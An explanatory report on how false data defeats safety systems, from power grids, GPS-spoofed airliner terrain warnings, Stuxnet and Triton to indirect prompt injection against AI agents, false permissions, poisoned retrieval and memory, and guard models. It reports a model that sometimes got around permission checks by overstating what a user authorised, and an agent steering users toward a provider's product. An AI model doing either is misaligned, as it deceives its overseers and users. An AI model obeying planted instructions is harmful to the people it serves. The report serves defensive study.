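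If operators know how large the forecast error can be, they can set the reserve from the worst case instead of the forecast. If the forecast can be at most 500 MW too low, a fixed reserve of 500 MW is enough. With a forecast of 7,500 MW, operators would then commit 8,000 MW of capacity. To cover an error of 1,200 MW, they would need five times the 240 MW they would otherwise hold at this load, and they would have to pay for that reserve even when nobody was attacking. Chao and colleagues recommend reserves that vary with conditions. For restarting a grid, they also suggest drawing more power from the less flexible sources at first, so that the flexible ones have room to correct errors later.

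The shield could use a similar margin. Grid2Op's guide describes simulating an action several times with loads and generation raised in steps of up to 10%, and choosing the action that withstands the largest increase. In the earlier example, a 6% increase would reveal the overload, so the shield could reject the action. This helps only if the simulated changes resemble the real error. A general increase might not reveal an overload on a particular line caused by a false forecast for one town. Stronger tests also block more harmless actions.

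Better protection of the data would make all these errors less likely. Chao and colleagues note that weather data often lack strong cryptographic authentication, which would let recipients verify the source of the data and detect any changes made in transit. Authentication would not help if the sender had already falsified the data. For safety-critical uses, Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only trusted sources, even though fewer observations may make forecasts less accurate. They also argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models until they can fully trust the data.

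Operators can also revise their plans as real readings arrive. If the forecast for 8 a.m. was 7,500 MW and the meters show 8,000 MW, they can raise the evening forecast and start another generator, provided it can be ready in time. Quick-starting generators therefore make a false forecast less dangerous. The same approach can help after a blackout. Chao and colleagues cite earlier research that used measurements from areas where power had been restored to update the forecasts for the rest. Operators using this method can check the actual load after each stage before closing the next switch. This requires correct meter readings, because an intruder who also falsified the meters could make the actual load appear to match the forecast.

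## Has a real safeguard been defeated this way?

Almost all the attacks described so far took place in simulations or controlled tests, but false data has also defeated real safeguards in at least two settings. Radio signals meant for drones and missiles have made the terrain warnings in airliners unreliable, mostly as a side effect. A computer worm was built to feed recorded readings to the system that protected uranium centrifuges in Iran. No published incident appears to involve the slow, undetected drift that Arnström and Teixeira simulated.

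### How an airliner checks for terrain

An airliner's terrain warning system is similar to the military's Auto GCAS, but it only warns the pilots to pull up and does not fly the plane itself.

The basic ground proximity warning system dates from the 1970s and uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, so it cannot detect a mountain ahead. Honeywell Aerospace's *EGPWS continues to evolve after 30 years* describes the enhanced version, introduced in 1996, which adds GPS positioning and a worldwide terrain database. The system locates the aircraft on the map, checks the terrain along its projected path and warns the crew if the ground ahead is too high.

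OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, gives the fullest account of how this fails. *Spoofing* means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a false position, altitude or time. If GPS is missing, the terrain system can take its horizontal position from the aircraft's motion sensors, but it relies on GPS to work out its altitude. When that altitude is false, the system therefore compares it directly with the map.

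Suppose an airliner cruises at 36,000 feet over 3,000-foot hills, so its true clearance is 33,000 feet. If a counterfeit signal gives its altitude as 1,000 feet, the computed clearance is −2,000 feet, and a loud voice warning tells the crew to pull up. The ordinary altimeter, which uses air pressure, still shows the correct height. The radio altimeter can't help because the ground is out of its range.

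### Why the receiver accepts the signal

GPS signals are very weak when they arrive, and the public ones carry no proof of origin. Receivers check the signals' integrity by recalculating the position several times, leaving out one satellite each time. If one result fits much better than the rest, the satellite left out is probably faulty. OPSGROUP notes that this check can't detect when all the signals are false and agree with each other. Bad-data detection in power grids has the same weakness.

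The false positions are often crude, typically 60 to 200 nautical miles or more from the true one. In the simulated attacks on safety filters, a jump that large would have set off the alarm. But jamming, which drowns out the real signals, often comes first. The receiver loses the satellites and, when it searches for them again, has no recent position to check the new one against, so it accepts the jump.

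Other equipment on board could still catch the error. In the presentation *GNSS RFI*, Boeing engineer Murphy (2026) explains that some aircraft systems cross-check satellite data against other sensors. Boeing designed those checks for signal failures, and nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. Other systems do little or no checking.

### Warnings hours after the spoofing

A false warning can come long after the aircraft has left the affected area. According to OPSGROUP, the terrain computer may keep a false position or altitude after the GPS receiver has recovered, which is why crews get surprise warnings as they approach their destination.

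The receiver may also seem to recover when it has not. It stores data about each satellite's orbit and replaces them when they expire. If false orbital data carry a future time stamp, the receiver can treat them as current and keep them. It works normally while it uses other satellites, but over the following hours those set and the affected ones rise, and its calculated position becomes steadily less accurate. OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case, citing the erratic recorded track of one flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024, which fits the explanation but does not prove it.

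### How often it happens

OPSGROUP counted 41,000 flights affected by spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. The daily average had risen to about 1,500, five times the level earlier that year. These figures come from position reports that aircraft broadcast, and they measure exposure to spoofing, not false warnings.

The workgroup had more detailed data from one air traffic control centre, whose controllers filed 2,021 reports of GPS interference between January and July 2024 and classified 595 of them as spoofing. The reports included 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that pilots had not coordinated with controllers. The true numbers are probably higher, since these include only reported events.

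Later counts show that interference has continued, but they measure different things. Murphy reports that 886 Boeing aircraft recorded a GPS event on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30%, between June 2024 and May 2025. Most of these events were losses of signal, and only 19% of the affected flights had position errors. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports 57.1 signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate but barely above the 2024 rate. In 2026, a researcher who tracks interference told CNN that it affected about 900 flights a day (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*).

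No public worldwide count of false terrain warnings appears to exist. IATA has proposed analysing them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks airlines to report every spoofing event, but they may leave out jamming that had no effect on safety. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 air traffic regions affected by jamming or spoofing in the previous week.

### Obey or ignore

In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a presentation from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Clausnitzer (2024) says the crew can either ignore the warning or follow the checklist and fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. They cannot mute the voice or turn it down.

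Obeying a false terrain warning is dangerous. An airliner at cruising height has little speed to spare, so a hard pull-up can bring it close to a stall. OPSGROUP received reports of speed dropping quickly into the red zone. Passengers not wearing seat belts may be injured, and the aircraft may climb towards other traffic. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns that the terrain warning takes priority over the collision warning system, so the crew may not be alerted to another aircraft in their path.

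False warnings can get crews into the habit of ignoring warnings. OPSGROUP found that crews had begun to treat terrain warnings with suspicion and react late, and it feared they would take genuine ones less seriously too. The FAA raises the same concern in its guide for pilots, in a passage Hunt quotes: "Once trust in these systems is lost, it can be difficult to regain." The pilot who warned that crews would turn off Auto GCAS was thinking of a single false climb, but airline crews have now had false warnings that lasted from cruising height until landing.

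Some crews switch the look-ahead warning off. OPSGROUP advises pilots to do this at cruising height before they enter a spoofing area, if the airline's procedures allow it. The risk is small there because almost no terrain reaches that high. The basic warnings from the radio altimeter stay active, and OPSGROUP tells pilots to obey them without delay because spoofing does not affect them. It also advises crews to set a reminder to restore their settings at a point on the route rather than at a set time, since the aircraft's clock may be wrong.

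Later in the flight, a crew that forgets to restore the function, or silences it again because the false warnings persist, descends without look-ahead protection. OPSGROUP considered routine flight without this protection one of its greatest concerns. It also proposed giving pilots about five seconds to assess a warning before reacting. At cruising height, that pause could prevent a needless stall, but close to a mountain it would use up time the crew might need.

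On most aircraft, the crew can stop the navigation computer from using GPS but cannot isolate the GPS receiver from the other systems that use it. This leaves the terrain system unprotected, although many pilots believe that changing the navigation setting protects it too.

### Could spoofing silence a real warning?

The system may also fail to warn of a mountain ahead if the false position is over flat country or the false altitude is too high. IATA lists missing warnings, as well as false ones, as a possible consequence. A missing warning would be equivalent to deactivating the system, but the public record appears to contain no crash in which spoofing suppressed a terrain warning.

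The crash most often linked to interference killed at least 38 of the 67 people on an Azerbaijan Airlines flight on 25 December 2024. According to the preliminary report summarised by Hunt, the pilots lost GPS near Grozny, received "pull up" warnings and failed twice to land in fog. They turned back and later lost their main flight controls. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Two navigation experts told CNN that the plane would probably have landed earlier without the interference. In their view, interference therefore contributed to the crash, but this does not show that a false terrain warning caused it.

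Opinions differ on how serious the overall risk is. About 70% of the 1,997 flight crew who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern as very high or extreme, though people worried about spoofing were probably more likely to answer. The president of the international pilots' federation told CNN that passengers need not worry about safety, but warned that pilots could lose trust in critical systems. EASA said in its July 2026 bulletin that the interference has become more severe, but did not classify it as an unsafe condition requiring a mandatory order.

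There is little evidence that anyone meant to deceive airliners. OPSGROUP found no targeted attack on a civilian aircraft and attributed most spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts. IATA also names military forces as the main source. But the people sending the signals know that airliners fly through them, and some states have continued despite requests from the UN's aviation agency.

### Repairs in progress

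In the short term, crews on some aircraft can restart the terrain computer in flight. Airlines that do this told OPSGROUP they saw no further false warnings on those flights. However, this evidence is anecdotal, and manufacturers worry that pilots could pull the wrong circuit breaker.

Permanent repairs are slower. In February 2025, a Honeywell engineer said that improved GPS receivers were still years away, though the company planned improvements to its terrain system for 2026 (Carey, 2025, *GPS Jamming, Spoofing Fixes Still ‘Years Away’*). Honeywell Aerospace now advertises a new model with better protection against jamming and spoofing but gives no test results. In August 2026, Murphy still listed updates to the terrain system as work in progress. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect interference to persist and see no short-term technical solution for all aircraft types (*European Aviation Action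 Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences*, 2026).

The plan therefore relies partly on procedures. EASA has introduced a radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", that pilots use to tell controllers they are climbing because of a satellite-based warning. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems.) Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way, even if the warning is false.

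IATA recommends that computers on the ground compare the pressure altitude each aircraft transmits with the lowest safe altitude in the area, and alert the controller if the aircraft is too low. Pressure altitude is measured without satellites, so false GPS altitudes cannot affect it, but the controller still has to know roughly where the aircraft is, from radar for example. On board, special antennas could suppress signals from a spoofer's direction. Authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites can help receivers recognise counterfeits, but authentication does not help against jamming.

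### Recorded readings in a centrifuge plant

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the clearest case of a tool built to deceive an industrial protection system. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fragile centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed.

Ralph Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code of the Stuxnet worm together with published pictures of the Natanz plant. Centrifuges there broke often, so the Iranians had built a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine and released excess gas pressure from the others. An early version of Stuxnet targeted this system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop while it interfered with the valves so that the pressure would rise.

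The plant's protection program kept working during this replay attack, but it received the recorded readings, which contained nothing to trigger a gas release or an alarm. The control room would have seen the same normal values.

Besides using false data, the attackers had to put their own code on the controller that ran the protection program, between that program and the sensors. With that access they could have caused a more obvious failure, but Langner concludes that they wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually so that the Iranians would blame their own equipment. Their choice supports the argument that an attacker with deep access may still prefer deception to brute force.

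A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how this version hid the change by sending normal-looking data to the monitoring software.

The code is strong evidence of what the attackers intended. Symantec's researchers examined the early version separately in 2013 and also found that it replayed normal readings, but they could not establish whether it had done any damage. No public log shows what the operators at Natanz saw, so accounts of this are inferred from the code. The evidence of damage comes from the period of the later version. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from international inspection data that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and they considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010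 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Journalists have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A safeguard can fail because of bad data even without an attacker. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle in the required way, so it was not strictly a safety filter. But it had the same weakness, because it overrode the pilots based on a measurement.

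The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610 that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated it before the airline installed it. MCAS kept pushing the nose down in response, and each time the captain raised it again, until the crew lost control. The committee listed the reliance on a single sensor as one of the contributing factors.

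The sensor on the other side of the nose gave correct readings throughout the flight. Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

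The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew used switches to cut power to the motor MCAS was driving, and landed safely. Switching off an automatic function can therefore save an aircraft, but switching off a terrain warning removes a protection the crew may need later.

In the Ethiopian crash, too, MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributes the sensor's failure to an electrical fault originating in production, while the US board considers a bird strike most likely. There is no evidence of hostile intent in either accident.

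When the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS switches itself off. As with the car's two position readings, the comparison does not show which sensor is wrong, but the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

### When attackers change the program instead

The Triton malware attacked a safeguard in a different way. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. FireEye (2017), a security company, reported that the intruders tried to reprogram the controllers, and that some of them detected a problem and stopped the plant. The shutdown led the owner to investigate and find the intrusion.

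FireEye inferred with moderate confidence that the intruders caused the shutdown by mistake and were preparing to cause physical damage. Trying to change a safety controller is strong evidence of hostile intent, since such a controller has little value to a spy or a thief. In 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment charging an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack, but no court has tested the charges.

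A rewritten program can ignore correct readings, so extra sensors or wider margins would not have protected this plant. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, said the plant had left the switch in the position that allowed changes.

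## How does outside text mislead a tool-using AI agent?

An AI agent reads text from strangers as part of its normal work, and that text alone can change what it does. An attacker may only have to publish a web page, send an email or comment on a support ticket to plant such text. The Triton intruders, by contrast, had to break into a guarded safety controller before they could change its program.

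Planting instructions in outside text that an agent reads is called *indirect prompt injection*. The browser company Brave explains in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* that the attacker never types anything to the agent. Brave also found that running a model on the user's own computer gives no protection, because the model still reads untrusted content.

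### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Rijo (2026) stresses in *Explaining prompt injection* that there is only one such sequence. The program that runs the agent joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the latest tool output into this sequence. The model then computes a likely continuation, which may be an answer or a tool call.

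Developers mark where each part of a model's input begins and train the model to prioritize the developer's and the user's instructions over tool output. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce. A model can treat most web pages purely as information and still occasionally act on a sentence in one as if the user had written it.

Planted text can change how an agent works or give it a new goal, while false sensor data has a more limited effect. A false meter reading enters a power grid's state estimator as a number in a fixed place, so it can distort the estimate but can't rewrite the estimator's equations or give the operators a new goal.

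Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### From a web page to an action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a library's opening hours and save them in a note. On the library's page, someone has planted a request for AI agents to add a reading-club meeting to the user's calendar.

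1. The user's request enters the model's input, after the developer's instructions.
2. The model proposes to open the library's page. A safeguard that checks tool calls passes this, since the task requires it.
3. The agent's program fetches the page and adds its text to the input, including any text that a human visitor would not see.
4. The model computes its next action from everything in the input. It may save the note, add the meeting, or do one after the other.
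5. If it proposes to add the meeting, the safeguard checks that action too. The user has allowed the assistant to edit the calendar, so a rule about permitted tools passes it.

An unwanted calendar entry does little harm, but the attack would follow the same stages if the planted sentence were an instruction to make a payment. The safeguard can't distinguish an action the user requested from one the page prompted, because the tool call looks the same in both cases.

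### Planted instructions and planted facts

Now suppose the page gives a false closing time but contains no instructions. The assistant saves the wrong time, and the user arrives to find the library shut. The assistant still did the user's task, but with false information.

A false permission is a planted claim about what the agent may do. If the user requires approval for every calendar entry, an attacker could write on the page that the user has already approved this one. An agent that accepts the claim adds the entry while still applying the user's rule.

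This is the closest match to the deactivation of the car's filter. In the true state, nobody approved the entry, but the agent has to estimate that state from text, and false text makes a forbidden action look permitted. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not fully solve this, because an agent has to take facts from documents to be useful.

### False approvals in network operations

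*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents that help run a computer network handle such claims. Network operators read tickets, alerts, logs and manuals from many sources, and a wrong configuration change can disconnect customers.

Each of the 130 scenarios gives a model a legitimate task, one document and a choice of simulated tools. Most of the tools perform low-risk actions, such as fetching logs or opening a ticket, but one reveals the network's internal layout and another changes a configuration. In 40 scenarios, the document contains nothing misleading. In another 40, it contains blunt instructions to break the rules, and in 40 more, it contains a plausible false claim, such as a manager's approval or an emergency authorization. The last ten involve a configuration change whose approval is in the official records.

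Without any defence, three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 attacked cases, compared with 1.7% when the document contained no attack.

| Defence | Unsafe actions after blunt instructions | Unsafe actions after plausible false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% |
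| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% |

The false claims worked better than the blunt instructions against an undefended model, and their relative advantage grew when the prompt contained safety instructions. A warning not to obey documents helps less when the document appears to satisfy the rules. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false permissions, though, because many of the plausible documents also included demands for urgent action.

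The second check used the same model but kept the planted text out by not showing it the document. The model had no approval records either, so it could not confirm whether anyone had authorized the change. The safety instructions in the prompt cut Llama's unsafe actions from 58.8% to 3.8%, but Qwen's only from 96.3% to 63.8%.

The ban on configuration changes stopped all approvals of changes, both false and genuine. The tool for viewing the network's layout was still available, which accounts for the remaining 5%.

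The most successful defence looked up the approval in a separate record and allowed a change only if the record showed a current approval for that tool, device and exact change. It blocked every unsafe action and allowed all the genuine changes. In a further test, Shayoni and colleagues altered the records in nine ways, such as by giving the wrong device or an expired time window, and the check rejected all 90 altered cases.

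That perfect score follows largely from the design, since none of the attacks could change the records. Shayoni and colleagues state this assumption. If someone falsified the approval record, the check would pass the dangerous change even with its rules intact, as the car's filter did when given a false position.

The tested models are far less capable than today's best, but stronger models show signs of the same weakness. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the tests that Anthropic published for those models in September 2026, reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection had improved. But it identifies a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1: a readiness to accept unverifiable claims of authorization in general, not only those in documents. The model also sometimes got around permission checks by overstating what the user had authorized. In those cases, the false data came from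 the model itself.

Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, showed a similar contrast in tests described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It did not follow a planted instruction to send out a secret in any of five runs, but it adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum in 6 of 44. The security company Gray Swan designed the forum test to tempt models into shortcuts, so Beam may have recognized that the fix was insecure.

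### Steering the person who approves

Many agents ask the user before they buy something, so the user is the last filter. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a product's provider could influence the user's decision through the agent. The provider could write only the text attached to its own product, and could not see the user's private information, change the product's listed facts or give the agent new permissions.

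The planted text directed the agent to favour the product, relate it to the user's needs and offer follow-up help. The agent had information about those needs that the provider lacked, so it supplied the personal reasons. GPT-5 acted as the agent in three simulated environments, and six models took turns as the user. Each decision involved three competing options.

| Environment | User approved the product with neutral text | User approved it with planted text |
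|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In a replay of 43 of the decisions, the simulated users approved 39 proposals that correctly matched the product to their needs and none that described the wrong configuration. The planted text was less effective when the product was worse than its competitors.

A recommendation of this kind can be accurate in every detail even though the agent selected the facts to suit the provider. A safeguard that checks facts and permissions may therefore find nothing wrong, and the user then approves the recommendation without knowing that it favors the provider.

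Users had more chances to object in longer conversations. In 25 tasks with up to five exchanges, such as deciding whether to take on unpaid work, the planted text raised the number of full approvals from two to six. The agent supported the provider's goal in 23 tasks, up from eight, so it often kept steering users who did not agree in the end.

These results come from simulated users, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that real people would respond at the same rates. They also didn't test any defences. Every product met the user's basic requirements, so the study shows how an agent can push a plausible but inferior option, but not whether it can sell people something they cannot use.

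### Poisoned document collections

Many agents search a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, before they answer. A search program picks the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can edit the collection can plant instructions, false facts or false permissions there and wait for someone to ask a related question.

A large collection of accurate documents offers little protection, because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added a handful of false passages per question to a collection of millions, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. A filter that compares many sensors can reject one false reading, but the model can't make that kind of comparison when the search leaves out the accurate documents.

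Later researchers applied the idea to agents that keep notes for future tasks. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) poisoned agents' memories and knowledge bases. Dong and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could plant false memories through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory. A poisoned memory can mislead an agent long after the attack, much as the terrain computers in airliners kept a false position after the spoofing stopped.

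The plausible attacks in *NetInjectBench* include poisoned knowledge-base entries and manual updates. Undefended models often chose unsafe actions after reading knowledge-base entries, as they did with most other kinds of document. The separate approval record blocked these attacks too, because a false entry in a manual does not create an approval. The approval record would not help with a false fact that no record covers, such as the wrong cause of a fault.

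### How often attacks succeed

The best current models resist most planted instructions in published tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarizes Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

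Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but that in some settings it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. In August 2026, its automated attacker took the place of the user in direct attacks on the version called Sol and succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. When the instructions arrived through emails, web pages, files or tool outputs, the average success rates for the model's three versions ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these figures describe OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach in real use.

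Models with downloadable weights vary much more. Reflection AI tested 11 such models by placing one fixed message in their tool outputs. The message was a request to complete another task first, written as if it came from the user. Each model faced 949 attacks in one set of tasks and 560 in another, with no defence in the prompt.

| Model | Success rate, first set | Success rate, second set |
|---|---|---|
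| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

A short instruction to treat tool output as data reduced the rates to 1.1% and 4.6% for Inkling, and to 0.3% and zero for Beam. But Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual indirect injection attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios the attacker could eventually find one that did.

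### Why the rates are hard to compare

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Two reports on the same model could therefore give attack success rates of 1% and 87%, if one counts single attempts and the other counts any success within 200. Real attempts are not independent, because every attack fails in some scenarios and a skilled attacker learns from failures, but the two methods still give very different rates.

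A fixed attack also tests less than an *adaptive* one, which changes in response to the model's defences. Reflection AI used the standard attack from a public benchmark. Developers can train their models to resist a published attack, so a score of zero may show only that a model resists that attack. The company warns that its results do not measure robustness against adaptive attackers.

Fresh attacks give a better picture. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied indirect injection through a large public competition, in work that involved Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Gray Swan has run new rounds of its competition during 2026. However, even an adaptive attacker may work better against some models than others. The attacker used to test Beam was trained against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution in comparing the attacker's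 results across models.

The rest of the system also affects how often attacks succeed. Inkling's attack success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% when only the prompt changed. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another model in Reflection AI's study, had a low rate partly because it often failed to act. Even without an attack, it completed only 22% of the second set of tasks.

In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) proposes a method for such comparisons based on a study of 14 models. The method uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time, which makes the cause of a difference in results easier to identify.

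Even a measured success rate of zero leaves some uncertainty. By Shayoni and colleagues' statistical method, no successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. That range covers only chance variation in similar trials, not new kinds of attack. OpenAI similarly writes of the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

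### Attacks outside the test environment

Criminals have begun to plant text for AI agents on websites. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The sites alone don't show that any agent paid.

Security researchers have also broken commercial agents. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that the company PromptArmor had used planted text to make Claude send out private data. A safeguard limited where the agent could send data, but it allowed the transfer because the address was approved. The attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included a browser assistant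 and an agent's stored memory, and Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

Attackers took control of well-known Instagram accounts by making a false claim directly to Meta's AI support assistant, rather than through a document. They asked it to connect other people's accounts to new email addresses, and it completed the account recovery process without proper proof of ownership. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", commented that the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection. It is closer to a false permission, since the assistant acted as though the person asking owned the account.

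### Better training or a different design

Researchers and companies disagree about whether training can make planted instructions harmless or the design of agents has to change. Supporters of training can point to recent progress. In Reflection AI's first set of tasks, the attack rate on DeepSeek's Flash model fell from 17.9% to zero between versions 4 and 4.1. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. OpenAI has built an automated attacker that learns by self-play, so it can search for weaknesses on a scale human testers could not match.

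Critics of relying on training point out that a model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organization OWASP, who calls prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it does not create a channel that can carry only data.

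Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor's input becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately, but language models don't enforce such a separation. The agency advised developers to limit the damage that a misled model can do.

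The laboratories are less optimistic than some of their test results suggest. OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic adds safeguards around its models in production. So in practice, the dispute is mostly about how much an agent should be allowed to do when its training is its only defense.

Whether an attack's success rate is acceptably low depends on how many agents read the planted text and how much harm a mistake would do. If 10,000 agents read a planted page and the attack works once in a thousand readings, about ten will follow the planted instruction. That may be acceptable for calendar entries but not for bank transfers.

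The network benchmark supports a design in which the model proposes an action and a separate program checks whether it is authorized. Shayoni and colleagues recommend adding safety instructions to the prompt as an extra layer, but keeping the approval check as the final boundary. This check works best where an organization already keeps reliable records of who may do what. A personal assistant often has no such record, because the user may never have decided which shops, people or websites to trust.

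Cleanly separating data from instructions would also not protect an agent from false information planted in the data. Even an agent that never followed instructions in a document would still need to know whether the account number on an invoice belongs to the supplier.

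## Do guard models change their verdicts when they read retrieved documents?

Many AI systems include a guard model, which is a separate language model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Because the guard is a language model, the text around a request can affect its verdict, even if that text is harmless and nobody planted it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added ordinary Wikipedia passages to harmful questions and found that about one verdict in nine changed, usually for the worse.

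### What a guard model reads

A guard model receives a list of forbidden categories, such as malware, fraud and privacy violations, followed by the text to judge. It scores the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the higher-scoring word is its verdict. An *input guard* checks the user's request before the main model answers, while an *output guard* checks the answer together with the request.

If a system retrieves documents, an input guard can check the question alone or the full prompt with the documents added. The full prompt includes everything the main model will read. Some output guards need the documents. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) mentions two, Lynx and Granite Guardian, that check whether a source document supports the answer.

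### Five guards and 6,795 harmful queries

She and her colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained as a guard model, and two general models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They turned the general models into guards by giving them the same instructions. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. For each query, a search program picked the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia. Each guard judged the query once alone and once with the passages.

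The researchers also tested these guard models as output guards. They gave eight language models the queries and passages, and collected 54,179 answers. The guards judged each answer twice, first with the query alone and then with the query and passages.

A *flip* is a case in which the two verdicts differ, and the *flip rate* is the share of cases that are flips. A *negative flip* turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. Only counting negative flips requires knowing the correct verdict. The queries were all harmful, so their correct verdict was clear. For the answers, the researchers labelled a sample of 150 flips by hand, 30 per guard.

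| | Verdicts on queries | Verdicts on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Negative flips, as a share of all flips | 72% | 64% of the sample |

Individual guards differed widely from the averages. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on queries but the lowest of the Llama Guards on answers, while gpt-oss-20b was second best on queries and worst on answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard that does well on one will do well on the other. For Llama Guard 3, only a third of the sampled flips on answers were negative, so the passages corrected more of its verdicts than they spoiled.

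### What this means for 1,000 harmful queries

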